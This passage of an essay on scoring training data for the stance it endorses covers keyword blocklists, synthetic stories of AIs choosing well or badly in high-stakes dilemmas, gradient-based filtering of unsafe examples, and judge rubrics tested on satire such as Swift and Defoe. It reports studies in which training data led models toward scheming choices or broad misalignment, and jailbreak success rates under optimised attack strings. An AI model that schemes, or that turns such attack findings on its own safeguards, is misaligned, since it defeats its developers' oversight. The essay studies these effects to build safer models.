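The blocklist doesn't separate stories that condemn the machine from stories that don't. A novel that mourns HAL's victims and a fan page that cheers him on both contain his name. The rule about pairs may even block more of the stories that condemn the machine, because a writer who calls a robot "evil" has supplied the second term. A story that admired a scheming robot in gentler language would be more likely to get through.

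The team also had language models write almost 15 million documents (about 11 billion tokens), including news articles, research papers and science fiction. In each one, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the good or the bad option, and the text explains why it avoided the other. The team added the documents with good choices to one model's training data and those with bad choices to another's, at about 1% of the total. They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of similar dilemmas. The table shows how often the models picked the bad option before any further training as assistants.

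| Training data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs that choose badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs that choose well | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents covered the dilemmas in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The good examples helped with both, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular dilemmas. The bad examples made a difference only on the article questions. Much of the benefit remained after further training as an assistant. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model that had read the bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one.

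These results support the view that depictions can affect a model's behaviour. They don't show whether an author's attitude changes the effect, because the team sorted the synthetic documents by what the AI did in them. Testing that would have required two sets of stories in which the AI schemes in the same way, one written to condemn the scheming and the other to admire it.

The good documents at least show that depicting temptation isn't always harmful. In many of them, the AI considers the bad option before rejecting it. The blocklist would probably have removed most of these documents, since they mention AIs alongside words for deception and danger. Yet they helped far more than filtering did.

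Both sets of fiction were much less effective than the synthetic documents. One set had 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special marker in place of "AI". Much of their text is plot and scenery, and their situations are less like the test questions, so these results may be weak evidence of how well fiction teaches values in general. The models were also small, and the test was multiple choice.

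### Measuring one document's effect

Training a new model to test each document would take far too much compute. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, October 2026) instead estimates each document's effect from gradients. The gradient for a document is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that determines how training on it would adjust the model. If a document's gradient resembles the gradients of unsafe replies, training on it should push the model in a similar direction.

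Let g(z) be the gradient for a training example z, and let C be a group of similar unsafe replies. Leaving aside an adjustment for the size of the gradients, the score is the average inner product:

score(z, C) = (1/|C|) Σ ⟨g(z), g(t)⟩, summed over all t in C.

A high score means the gradients point the same way. To reduce computation, the method uses only the last four blocks of a small model and compresses each layer's gradient into two short lists of numbers, u and v. The inner product is then a sum over layers, Σ (u(z)·u(t))(v(z)·v(t)). The team processed all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public set of prompts and replies for training assistants, in about an hour on eight processors.

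They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most like those of unsafe replies, and trained several models on the rest. For comparison, they had Qwen 3 8B score every example with the 0 to 5 rubric from *Safety Pretraining*, and removed the worst-scoring 20%. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded when an attacker added an optimised string of characters.

| What the team removed | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
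|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| A random fifth | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| The rubric judge's worst fifth | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| The fifth most like unsafe replies by gradient | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

Gradient filtering did best on all four models, and the rubric did little better than chance. However, the comparison puts the rubric at a disadvantage. Its judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of nearly every maths, coding and science subset, which suggests that most of those examples had the same score and that the random tie-break chose among them. If so, only about 5% of the data scored worse than the tied group, and the rest of the 20% that the judge removed was close to a random sample. Results for Llama 3.2 1B fit this explanation. Removing the judge's worst 10% lowered the success rate from 38% to 35%, while removing 40%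 raised it to 43%.

The examples removed by gradient show that an example's effect can differ greatly from the stance it expresses. In one, a user typed "hi" and the assistant offered to help. In another, the assistant refused to help with illegal pornography. In one maths subset, the removed examples were more likely to contain Python error messages, which express no harmful attitude. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and don't claim that the features themselves cause harm.

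An effect score also depends on the model that computes it. In a separate test, the team used a Mistral model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure computer code. They compared the gradients of insecure and secure programs with those of the model's harmful replies, and the insecure program scored higher in 86.5% of random pairs. With the original Mistral model, it scored higher in only 43.1%, slightly worse than chance. The Tulu filter was less sensitive to the choice of model, since gradients from one small Qwen model also helped with Llama and Olmo. But the team tested the filter only on prompts and replies, and only for safety, so how it would score Swift's satire is unknown.

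Stance may still help explain a text's effect. Reddy and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code made models broadly misaligned, but not when the code was framed as educational material. This is close to a contrast pair, since the code was similar and the purposes differed. But the educational purpose was explicit, whereas a satirist leaves the purpose for the reader to infer, and a model might not learn from a purpose it fails to detect.

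### Choosing a target for each use

The implied author is the most workable target for a filter that reads anonymous web pages, because the judge has only the text. This target also suits developers who keep flagged documents and insert comments on them, as Minder and colleagues did. A useful comment on *Porphyria's Lover* has to separate the murderer's outlook from the poem's, and a gradient score doesn't describe that difference.

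The informed reader is a better target when a corpus records where its texts came from. Books, newspapers and archived magazines often come with a title, a date and a publisher, and the name of a satirical newspaper can show that an article is satire when the text alone leaves this unclear. The developer has to give the judge this information, and should include it for sincere publications too, or the judge may learn to treat any named source as a sign of satire.

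The writer's real intention matters most when the decision is about a person, for example whether to ban the woman from the message board. Blame depends partly on what she meant, so she should have a chance to explain. Removing her monologue from a corpus doesn't accuse her of anything, and nobody could ask millions of writers what they meant.

A score for the speaker's attitudes works only as a content rating, much like a score from the *Safety Pretraining* rubric.

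Effect is the right target for predicting what training will do. A developer who could measure it reliably for ordinary documents would have good reason to let it overrule the other targets when choosing training data. For now, the best evidence covers large batches of text about AI, and prompts and replies for assistants. Developers can use such measurements to check a filter based on stance, but they should store the two scores separately. Merging them into one score for harmful values could give the assistant that answered "hi" a worse score than the hill man.

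## What instructions about stance correct

A developer can tell a judge in one sentence to score the implied author's outlook, but the judge may not do it. Researchers have also tried to keep models from scoring literal content by adding definitions and exemptions, showing worked examples, making the model answer questions before it decides, and asking for two scores instead of one. Most of these experiments tested related tasks, such as moderating comments or explaining satirical news, so they give only indirect evidence about how a judge would score *A Modest Proposal*.

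### Definitions and worked examples

Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 often mistook replies to hateful posts for hate, so they revised the prompt in three ways. The original prompt defined hateful content and asked the model whether a text was hateful. One revision added an instruction that a text isn't hateful if it quotes or paraphrases hate speech in order to rebut it. Another instead gave five labelled examples, three hateful remarks and two replies. One reply repeated a remark word for word and the other paraphrased one, so the model saw much the same language with opposite labels. The third combined the instruction and the examples, defined use and mention, and stated before each example's answer whether the text used the hateful language or mentioned it.

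The table gives GPT-4's results in 2024 for both hate and misinformation.

| Prompt | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Hateful posts caught | Replies to misinformation wrongly flagged | False posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.89% | 80.00% | 10.21% | 91.98% |
| With examples | 5.02% | 79.81% | 5.28% | 86.09% |
| With the instruction | 5.41% | 79.81% | 7.33% | 89.57% |
| Definition, instruction, examples and reasoning | 1.55% | 77.61% | 4.18% | 89.57% |

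The examples and the instruction each removed about 40% of the false alarms about hate, and the full prompt removed 83%. Those percentages would fit a drop from 23 wrongly flagged replies to 13, 14 and 4, so the result for hate probably depends on only a few texts. On the larger misinformation set, the full prompt removed 59%. The full prompt added the definition and the reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference.

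GPT-4 missed only slightly more harm in exchange, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, did worse. With the full prompt, it wrongly flagged 73% fewer replies to misinformation, but it also caught 27% fewer of the posts that really were misinformation. A developer who uses a small model to read millions of pages can't assume that it will follow such an instruction as well as a large one does.

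The instruction and the examples both describe a writer who openly rebuts what he repeats, so a judge could follow them exactly and still flag Swift's pamphlet. The distinction helps with *Porphyria's Lover* only if the judge treats the entire monologue as words that Browning mentions, and none of the five examples would teach it to do that.

### Warnings and exemptions

Minder and colleagues include a short stance instruction, "Depiction ≠ endorsement", in the prompt for a model that grades the comments they insert into training documents. They add that "fiction depicting conflict is not itself a charter violation", where the charter is their written list of values. But they require a comment to cite the relevant article of the charter whenever acts such as sexual violence or exploitation appear, even in fiction. Another passage extends this to satire and describes the purpose as "contextualization,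 not accusation".

A comment on *Porphyria's Lover* may rightly say that the poem presents a murderer's excuses without endorsing them. But if the comment doesn't cite article 2.1, on physical safety, the grader must give it a 2 or less for its use of the charter, and a 2 on any measure is enough for rejection. A good comment on a sincere call to murder would cite the same article, so the citation records what the text shows, and only the rest of the comment can express the text's stance. This works when a model writes a comment on each document, but a filter that only counted citations would treat the poem and the call to murder alike.

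The warning also gives no method for distinguishing depiction from endorsement. The guidelines for the model that writes the comments are more useful, because they distinguish a text that portrays wrongdoing from one that "glorifies or normalises it". An article on sexual violence similarly separates critical, empathetic or documentary framing from framing that makes the harm look glamorous or normal. The warning's own effect is hard to isolate because it is one line in a prompt of several pages.

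A rubric can instead list what doesn't count as harmful. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models such a rule. It classes a text as unsafe if explicit sensitive expressions dominate it, repeat or are severe, and exempts expressions that are brief, mild, incidental or not central. An enthusiastic comment with one swear word for emphasis should pass. The models still flagged far too many texts. On a set of online comments, they caught 83% to 94% of the texts that broke the rule, but only 57% to 63% of their labels were correct, and most of the errors were false positives. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the same rule without its exemptions, so the exemptions may have helped, though not enough.

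### Questions before the score

Booth describes reading irony as a sequence of steps, which suggests having a judge work through similar steps before it answers. Gupta and colleagues tested this on satirical news. For the baseline, they asked the model for a straightforward explanation of what an article satirises. In a second prompt, they described unreliable narrators and took the model through four steps, from identifying the type of narrator to identifying the gap between the narrator's account and the implied author's belief.

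By the paper's count, the second prompt improved explanations in 16 of 17 comparisons. That count may be slightly off, because the published scores for the small open models contain only 16 comparisons, but explanations improved in 15 of those and got worse in one. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on *The Onion* rose from 2.91 to 3.80 out of 5.

Gupta and colleagues then tested a control prompt without the literary theory. It kept the four steps but asked for the main satirical technique instead of the narrator type, and for what "the writer actually believes" instead of the implied author's belief. The control beat the baseline in all eight comparisons and the unreliable-narrator prompt in seven. Mistral-7B's average on *The Onion* was 2.45 with the baseline, 3.02 with the unreliable-narrator prompt and 3.32 with the control.

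Removing the theory didn't lower the models' marks, so they didn't need Booth's vocabulary to answer the questions, though his theory may have helped the researchers choose them. The two better prompts share the steps, so the steps are the likelier cause of the improvement. The control prompt also drew the longest answers, and the judge may have rewarded length or the presence of all four requested parts. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing measurable from the unreliable-narrator prompt, going from 4.91 and 4.98 to 5.00. They had almost no room to improve on this scale, so a harder test might still show a benefit.

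Explaining satire better doesn't necessarily make a model's value scores better. One article mocks companies that use rainbow branding every year but won't rescue Sydney's Mardi Gras. With the baseline prompt, a small model answered that the article satirises these companies' hypocrisy. The answer got 2 out of 5 because it didn't explain how the satire works. With the steps, the model said much the same about the companies but also described the gap between narrator and implied author, and got 5. A value judge needs only the article's stance, which the first answer had already identified.

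The steps didn't prevent mistakes about what was real, either. For the article about the woman who promises to read twenty books, the mark for the explanation rose from 2 to 5, but the mark for identifying the satire's target fell from 3 to 1 because the model invented a biography for her. Across the study, marks for the target hardly differed between the three prompts. Every prompt told the model that it was reading satire, so the study didn't test whether the steps cause false alarms on sincere articles. A model told to describe a gap between what a text says and what its author believes might invent one in a sincere manifesto.

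In another extra step, used before some runs, a model labelled each sentence of the article as real or exaggerated. This lowered marks for the target in 14 of 16 comparisons, apparently because the models stopped using exaggerated sentences as clues to real events. Swift's remark that landlords have devoured the parents would presumably be labelled exaggerated, but it is one of the best clues to whom he is attacking. A rubric should therefore put questions about the whole text before requests for particular sentences as evidence.

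### Separate scores for what a text shows and what it endorses

Under the highest-score rule in the *Safety Pretraining* rubric, one violent passage can decide the result. Giving two scores would avoid this if a judge can keep them separate. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar. Besides the rule about explicit expressions, they gave the models an endorsement rule, under which a text is unsafe only if its author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour, or presses others towards it. Each model applied each rule to the same texts in separate runs.

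The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both strong models that newer ones have since overtaken. The last two columns cover texts whose correct labels for explicitness and endorsement differ. Random guessing would get both labels right 25% of the time.

| Texts | Endorsing texts found, GPT-5.2 | Endorsing texts found, Gemini | Both labels right, GPT-5.2 | Both labels right, Gemini |
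|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments (Civil Comments) | 33% | 25% | 74% | 72% |
| Social media posts (X-Sensitive) | 38% | 30% | 78% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 90% | 80% | 41% | 54% |
| Messages to chatbots (ToxicChat) | 73% | 16% | 55% | 56% |

On the first two sets, the models usually separated explicitness from endorsement when the labels differed. But a model that labelled almost everything explicit and almost nothing endorsed would also do well on many of those texts, and both models leaned that way, since they missed most of the texts that endorsed harm. Accuracy alone hides these misses when few texts endorse harm, as with the online comments, where Gemini labelled 92% correctly for endorsement but found only a quarter of those that endorsed harm.

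The reference labels are also uncertain. GPT-4.1 scored the texts, and a formula turned its scores into labels. Five people checked 200 examples and agreed with one another about endorsement only 71% of the time, although their majority vote matched the formula in 84% of cases. The formula counts an author's support for the event or topic a text describes, while the models were asked about harmful behaviour. An author who strongly supports a tougher sentence for a murderer might count as endorsing under the formula but not under the models' instructions, so some of the apparent misses may come from this difference.

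Still, the formula is useful as a design. Let *h* be a text's score for harmful themes, *s* its score for the author's support, and *d* its score for the author's distance from what the text describes, each from 0 to 10. The text counts as endorsing harm if

h > 3, s > 3 and s − d > 2.

In this formula, distance can lower the result, which nothing in the *Safety Pretraining* rubric can do. If a judge thinks Swift's narrator speaks for Swift, it might score the pamphlet h = 10, s = 10 and d = 0, and the pamphlet fails. If it recognizes Swift's stance, it might give s = 0 and d = 10, and the pamphlet passes with its harmful theme still recorded. The formula can't make the judge read the stance correctly, but it ensures that a correct reading changes the outcome.

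Copyright lawyers have a similar problem with parody, which copies a work to do something else with it. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) describes an LLM judge that applies the parody exception in European Union law. Following the EU court's *Deckmyn* ruling, the judge checks whether a text evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and expresses humour or mockery. It also considers whether an exception would strike a fair balance between the owner's interests and free expression. It breaks each legal test into narrower questions with definitions and fixed answer levels, then weighs the answers in one judgement.

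A value judge could borrow the narrower questions but not the criteria. A comic strip that mocks immigrants can evoke an older strip, differ from it and express mockery just as well as one that mocks bigots. Weighing the answers together could also let plenty of humour offset contempt. The parody judge compares two texts, whereas a judge reading Swift has no copy of the economic writing he was echoing. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts need to check how far the scores correspond to infringement.

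### Whose definition the judge applies

All of these instructions depend on the judge applying the definition in the prompt, not the one it learned in training. The two definitions usually lead to the same label, so high accuracy doesn't show which one the model followed. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) shuffled the definitions that political scientists use to classify texts, attaching each one to the wrong label, to see which the model would follow. If the prompt gives "march" the definition of a rally, a model that follows the prompt should label a rally "march".

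The table shows Mistral-7B's results, averaged over ten shufflings. The last column is the share that a random choice among the labels would match, calculated by division.

| Texts | Number of labels | Followed the new definition | Kept the original meaning | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US news reports of protests | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 12.5% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 8.3% |
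| Sentences from party manifestos | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 2.0% |

The model followed the new definitions about as often as expected by chance. Training on correctly labelled examples made it more accurate on the normal task but no more likely to follow the prompt. In all six combinations of model and dataset, training made the model more likely to keep the original meaning, by 5 to 29 percentage points. A developer who trains a judge on scores from an old rubric and then edits the rubric may therefore keep getting scores based on the old one.

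Examples had more effect. When the labels on the examples in the prompt matched the shuffled definitions, the models followed those definitions much more often. The one worked example in the *Safety Pretraining* rubric treats "I" as the writer, so leaving it in place would work against any new sentence about narrators. Randomly chosen examples lowered accuracy in every comparison. Relevant ones helped, largely because similar texts tend to share a label. On the two tasks with large improvements, copying the most common label among the nearest examples, without using a language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement. Examples of people rebutting hate may therefore do little to help a model score a murderer's monologue.

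Asking a model to call a rally a march is extreme, and the models were small. A stance instruction is a smaller change, because it keeps the word "harmful" and adjusts what the word covers. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested changes of this kind on Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They used rival published definitions of six concepts, including terrorism, fake news and hate speech. They also paraphrased some definitions without changing the rules, to control for the effect of wording alone.

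Swapping definitions changed 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model, while paraphrasing a definition changed 1.4% to 22.2%. The swap changed more labels than the paraphrase for every concept and model, so current models do respond to a definition. Even a modest edit can matter. Replacing the 2021 version of one protest definition with its 2024 successor lowered the share of texts the models counted as protests by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

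Mamaev and colleagues discount the 61.0%, which comes from Sonnet's labels for fake news. The texts were single sentences that lacked facts that some definitions require, and Sonnet gave nearly all of them the same label under most of the prompts. Labels for hate speech, the concept closest to value scoring, changed least. The four definitions may simply agree about most comments, or the models may have learned a concept of hate speech that a prompt can't easily change. A changed label also isn't necessarily correct. Gemma and Qwen correctly answered at least 94% of questions about what the definitions required, but applying a definition to a doubtful case is harder than stating what it requires.

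A longer rubric can raise accuracy without fixing a judge's misreading of stance. Mamaev and colleagues cite an experiment in which fuller written guidance raised a model's F1 score from 0.457 to 0.633, but no method scored above 0.20 after the researchers shuffled the definitions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) also points out a problem on the developer's side, since the written rules are part of the measuring instrument and a model without examples has to rely on their wording. Human raters who work together may agree among themselves that parody doesn't count as advocacy, but an LLM judge can apply that agreement only if someone writes it into the rubric.

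One way to reduce the conflict is to avoid redefining familiar labels. If a rubric uses "unsafe" to mean "approves of harm", the model may score by its existing definition of "unsafe" instead. Calling the two scores "shown" and "endorsed" should make this less likely, although nobody has tested those names.

### A rewritten rubric

The rubric below scores the implied author's outlook. The judge answers the rubric's questions before scoring, isn't asked to name a narrator type, and records what the text shows separately from what the implied author endorses.

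> Read the document and answer these questions in order. Use the text and general knowledge, but not what you remember about the text's author or reputation.
>
> 1. Speaker: Who is speaking? Do not assume that "I" is the writer or that "I" is invented.
> 2. Surface claim: In one sentence, what does the speaker claim, recommend or describe at face value?
> 3. Implied view: In one sentence, what does the text as a whole lead a reader to think of that claim or act? The text may agree with the speaker, disagree, or take no side.
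> 4. Textual evidence: Quote the words that best support your answer to question 3, and the words that count most against it. A label such as "satire" or "only joking" is not enough on its own, and neither is a polite tone.
> 5. Shown, 0 to 5: How serious is the worst harm that appears in the text, regardless of the speaker or the implied view? 0 = none. 1 = only in jokes or passing mentions. 2 = minor harm or insults. 3 = serious harm without detail. 4 = serious harm in detail. 5 = extreme or mass cruelty in detail.
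> 6. Endorsed, 0 to 5 or U: How far does the implied view approve of harm or contempt? 0 = not at all. 1 = it makes light of suffering, without contempt. 2 = mild contempt. 3 = it excuses serious harm or treats some people as worth less. 4 = it recommends serious harm. 5 = it urges killing or extreme cruelty. Do not raise this score because Shown is high, or lower it because the text is funny or well written.
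>
> Answer U (undetermined) if the evidence supports two readings whose Endorsed scores differ by 2 or more, or if the text breaks off before its view is clear. Give the score for each reading.

Question 4 includes a request for contrary evidence because a model that has to find a hidden meaning will often find one. It also requires the judge to look for signs of irony in a text that seems sincere. A developer should add worked examples that pair a satire with a sincere text on the same subject. The satires should be obscure, because a model that recognises Swift can interpret him correctly without following the steps.

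The U option lets a judge mark doubtful cases. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that a model forced to decide a truly ambiguous case relies on its own values, though its decision appears to follow from the rubric. The anonymous monologue about hill people and valley people should get a U, with a 4 for the sincere reading and a low score for the satirical one. Mamaev and colleagues gave their models a similar option for texts that lack what a definition requires. A developer can leave documents marked U out of the classifier's training sample or have a person read some of them.

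The next table applies the rubric to the four texts. The answers come from reading the texts by hand, and no model has been tested with this rubric.

| | *A Modest Proposal* | *Porphyria's Lover* | The bereaved family | The argument about people over eighty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A calm man with a scheme, whose scruples don't fit it | A man who has just killed a woman | A grieving relative | Someone arguing in earnest |
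| Surface claim | Ireland should sell 100,000 infants a year as meat | The killing was painless and she got what she wanted | The body might go out with the rubbish | Doctors should stop treating people over eighty who can't pay their way |
| Implied view | Those who own and govern Ireland already live off its poor, and decent remedies exist | He is deluded, and the killing was wrong | The family loved him and are joking because it hurts | The same as the surface claim |
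| Evidence for | Landlords have "already devoured most of the Parents"; he forbids talk of humane remedies | "quite sure"; "And yet God has not said a word!" | The mother sits on the stairs with the wrong tie until dark | The comparison with putting down a suffering dog, which nothing contradicts |
| Evidence against | He never withdraws the proposal, and his sums are careful | No line condemns him | The jokes about bags and garden waste | The polite tone, which isn't enough |
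| Shown | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Endorsed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A filter with a threshold of 3 on Endorsed would flag only the argument about people over eighty, which scored no higher than Swift under the *Safety Pretraining* rubric. A developer who wants a content rating, for example to keep certain texts out of a corpus for children, can still use the high Shown scores for Swift and Browning. Working instructions for causing harm need a separate check, because a weapon recipe is just as usable in a text that condemns weapons.

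The result for *Porphyria's Lover* is the least certain of the four. A careful judge that saw only the poem's sixty lines might reasonably answer U, giving 0 for one reading and 3 for another in which the poem endorses the lover's excuses. If the judge also saw the heading "Madhouse Cells", it would have better grounds for a 0.

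## What no instruction can settle

A judge that follows the rewritten rubric perfectly will score *A Modest Proposal* correctly. It will still fail on some texts, either because their words fit two opposite stances equally well or because they do two things at once and one score can't record both.

### A satire that its readers missed

In December 1702 Daniel Defoe, who later wrote *Robinson Crusoe*, anonymously published a pamphlet called *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*. Its speaker is a furious churchman who wants to be rid of the Dissenters, Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England. Defoe was a Dissenter himself. Queen Anne had just come to the throne, and Parliament was debating a bill to stop Dissenters from qualifying for public office by taking Anglican communion once a year. A clergyman named Henry Sacheverell was comparing Dissenters to vipers in his sermons.

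The speaker tells the Dissenters that "the time of mercy is past". He rejects each reason for tolerating them (they are numerous, the country is at war, the Queen has given her word). When an imagined critic calls this cruel, he replies that killing a snake or a toad may be cruel, but its poison makes the killing a charity to one's neighbours. He thinks fines are too light and wants a law to banish anyone found at a Dissenting meeting and hang the preacher. He expects a few examples would bring everyone else back to church.

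Some churchmen welcomed Defoe's pamphlet as a defence of their own views, while others suspected irony. The government charged him with seditious libel once it knew he was the author. He stood in the pillory three times in July 1703 and stayed in prison until November.

In a 1703 volume, *A Collection of the Writings of the Author of the True-Born English-Man*, Defoe explains that he had only put into plain English what the churchmen were hinting at, "making other Peoples thoughts speak in his Words". That is close to Sperber and Wilson's account of irony as an echo. He also complains that "not one man can see it, either Churchman or Dissenter".

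A judge looking for irony in the pamphlet would find a few possible signs of it. In a line Swift could have written, the speaker says that if the English must spare the Dissenters, it would be more rational to "summon our own to a general massacre" than to leave their children at the Dissenters' mercy. The speaker also praises Moses as meek and merciful, then says he cut the throats of thirty-three thousand Israelites, though the English Bible gives about three thousand. But sincere, angry preachers also exaggerate and get numbers wrong.

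Defoe's text lacks the usual signs of irony. His speaker hardly hesitates, whereas Swift's narrator has scruples that don't fit his scheme. Expelling a religious minority was also a real policy, unlike eating infants, and Defoe's speaker cites the French king's expulsion of Protestants as a success. Under the rubric, the sincere reading gets a 5 for Endorsed, because it urges killing, and the ironic reading gets a 0. The right answer from the text alone is U.

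The literary scholar Ashley Marshall thinks the pamphlet has no irony for readers to find, because it is a counterfeit that Defoe didn't intend anyone to decode. If she is right, a judge that takes it as sincere has read it as Defoe wanted. Whether the pamphlet should then count as harmful depends on whose attitude the rubric scores.

### Poe's law

The same difficulty has been called *Poe's law* on the internet since 2005, when people on a Christian discussion site were arguing about creationism, the belief that God created living things directly. One of them remarked that a winking smiley had saved another's joke from being taken seriously. A third, Nathan Poe, replied that unless a parody of a creationist included a smiley or some other blatant sign of humour, *someone* would take it for the real thing. People now apply the law to parodies of any extreme view.

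Poe claimed only that somebody will be fooled. That leaves room for most readers, and a good judge, to recognise most parodies. Defoe's pamphlet is a harder case, and a little probability shows why. Let x be the text. Then

P(satire | x) / P(sincere | x) = [P(x | satire) / P(x | sincere)] × [P(satire) / P(sincere)].

The last fraction gives the odds of satire before anyone reads the text. The fraction before it compares how likely a satirist and a sincere writer are to produce exactly these words. For a perfect imitation this ratio is 1, so reading the text doesn't change the odds. If one in fifty pamphlets of this kind is satire, the chance of satire stays at 2%. If, because of the line about a massacre, a satirist is five times as likely as a sincere writer to produce the text, the chance rises to about 9%. In either case, a judge forced to choose would reasonably call the pamphlet sincere,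 even though it is satire.

### What the source adds

More information can help a great deal. The 1702 edition of Defoe's pamphlet names no author, and its imprint gives only the place and year. A 1703 edition attributes the pamphlet to the author of *The True-Born English-Man*, a satirical poem, describes it as "taken from" Sacheverell's sermon and others, and includes Defoe's explanation. A judge that received this edition would have good reason to give the pamphlet a 0.

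The table shows what each kind of information would add in Defoe's case.

| Information | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Churchmen were attacking Dissenters in earnest that winter, so a sincere attack is more likely | Whether this is one of those attacks |
| Publisher | Nothing, because the 1702 imprint names none | Everything, though the name of a satirical newspaper would nearly settle a modern case |
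| Author | A Dissenter who had written satire is unlikely to want Dissenters hanged | Whether the attribution is right |
| Similar texts | The vipers come from Sacheverell | Whether the writer is mocking Sacheverell or agrees with him |
| Later explanation | The writer meant to expose the churchmen | Whether to believe him |

The date would mislead a judge here. A judge uses context to decide what to expect, and a good parodist times the parody for when people expect the real thing.

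The explanation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Defoe wrote it while in trouble with the government and used it to ask for pardon, so he had a strong motive to say he had been misunderstood. Some readers weren't persuaded. The title page of a hostile 1703 reply, *The shortest-Way with the dissenters*, advertises a discussion of the author's explanation and an exposure of "his hellish designs". Historians believe Defoe because his politics and other writings support him, but most web pages have no such record.

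Information about the source can also distort a judge's reading. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes a tool that estimates how likely a text is to be misinformation that spreads. The tool withholds the source from its LLM judge because earlier research found that models agreed closely about unattributed texts but became systematically biased once they knew the source. The same could happen with satire. A judge may stop looking for contempt in an article if it sees the name of a satirical site, or miss a critic's parody of an extremist site if it sees that site's name.

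A developer can limit the damage by having the judge score the text alone, then again with the source. If the Endorsed score changes by two points or more, it depends on the source, and somebody should check that the source is correct. For anonymous pages, the judge still has no evidence beyond the text itself.

### Viewers who saw different shows

Disagreement can persist even when everyone knows the source. On *The Colbert Report*, the comedian Stephen Colbert played a blustering conservative commentator. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) studied how 332 people understood him. Liberals and conservatives found him about equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to say he was only pretending to joke and really meant what he said, while liberals were more likely to see satire. More conservative participants were also more likely to think Colbert disliked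 liberalism.

Colbert still had a definite stance. He was playing a character, and viewers who thought otherwise were mistaken. The result matters more for choosing the people who check a judge's scores. If they all share one political outlook, they may agree and still be wrong, and a judge tuned to their labels will learn to make the same mistake.

The results of an older study are harder to explain by viewers missing the joke. *All in the Family*, an American comedy that began in 1971, is about Archie Bunker, a bigoted working man who argues with Mike, his liberal son-in-law. *Archie Bunker's Bigotry* (Vidmar and Rokeach, 1974) surveyed 237 adolescents in the American Midwest and 130 adults in Canada. Most enjoyed the programme. The more prejudiced viewers were more likely to admire Archie over Mike and to think Archie won.

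These viewers could agree that Archie was prejudiced and still disagree about whose side the show was on, which is the rubric's third question. The show gives some support to both answers, because Archie is funny, works hard and houses the son-in-law who keeps insulting him. A judge might reasonably conclude that the show mocks bigotry and also portrays the bigot fondly. The survey can't show whether watching made anyone more prejudiced, since prejudiced people may have liked Archie from the start.

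Researchers who label irony usually settle such disagreements by majority vote, but Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) kept them in the *EPIC* corpus. They had 74 people from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States label 3,000 short exchanges from Reddit and Twitter as ironic or not, with about five people reading each. They published every individual label, so a developer can see whether readers were unanimous or split three to two, and whether the split follows nationality, age or gender.

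Disagreement among readers also limits how well any judge can do. If a share p of readers call a text ironic, the best single label matches the view of only a share equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. If readers split three to two, even a perfect judge disagrees with 40% of them. Someone who sees only the majority label might count that disagreement as the judge's error.

Expert annotators with plenty of evidence still disagree about irony. In *Beyond Binary Classification*, De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026) collected 828 short videos in Spanish and had teams of three trained annotators label them for sexism, irony and humour. For the labels based on the full video, the annotators could hear the speaker's voice and see the images. A judge of web pages can do neither. The table shows the annotators' agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

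| Question | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the video sexist? | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Does it contain sexist irony? | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Does it contain non-sexist irony? | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Does it contain sexist humour? | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Does it contain non-sexist humour? | 0.00 | 0.39 |

So the annotators usually agreed on whether a video was sexist, even though they often disagreed about whether it was ironic. That is encouraging for value scoring, where the verdict matters more than which device was used. The low figures are also partly due to how rare irony was in these videos, since a few disagreements about a rare label are enough to pull this measure towards zero.

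Annotators can resolve some disagreements by talking. In Metin and Keküllüoğlu's study, the three people who labelled Turkish posts for sarcasm settled all but five of their disputes this way. A developer should ask annotators for their evidence before concluding that a text is undecidable, because one of them may know something the others don't, or may have missed a line.

### Irony that carries prejudice

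A judge may identify irony correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A writer can be ironic about any claim they reject, including a humane one, but readers who know Swift can easily associate irony with humane views.

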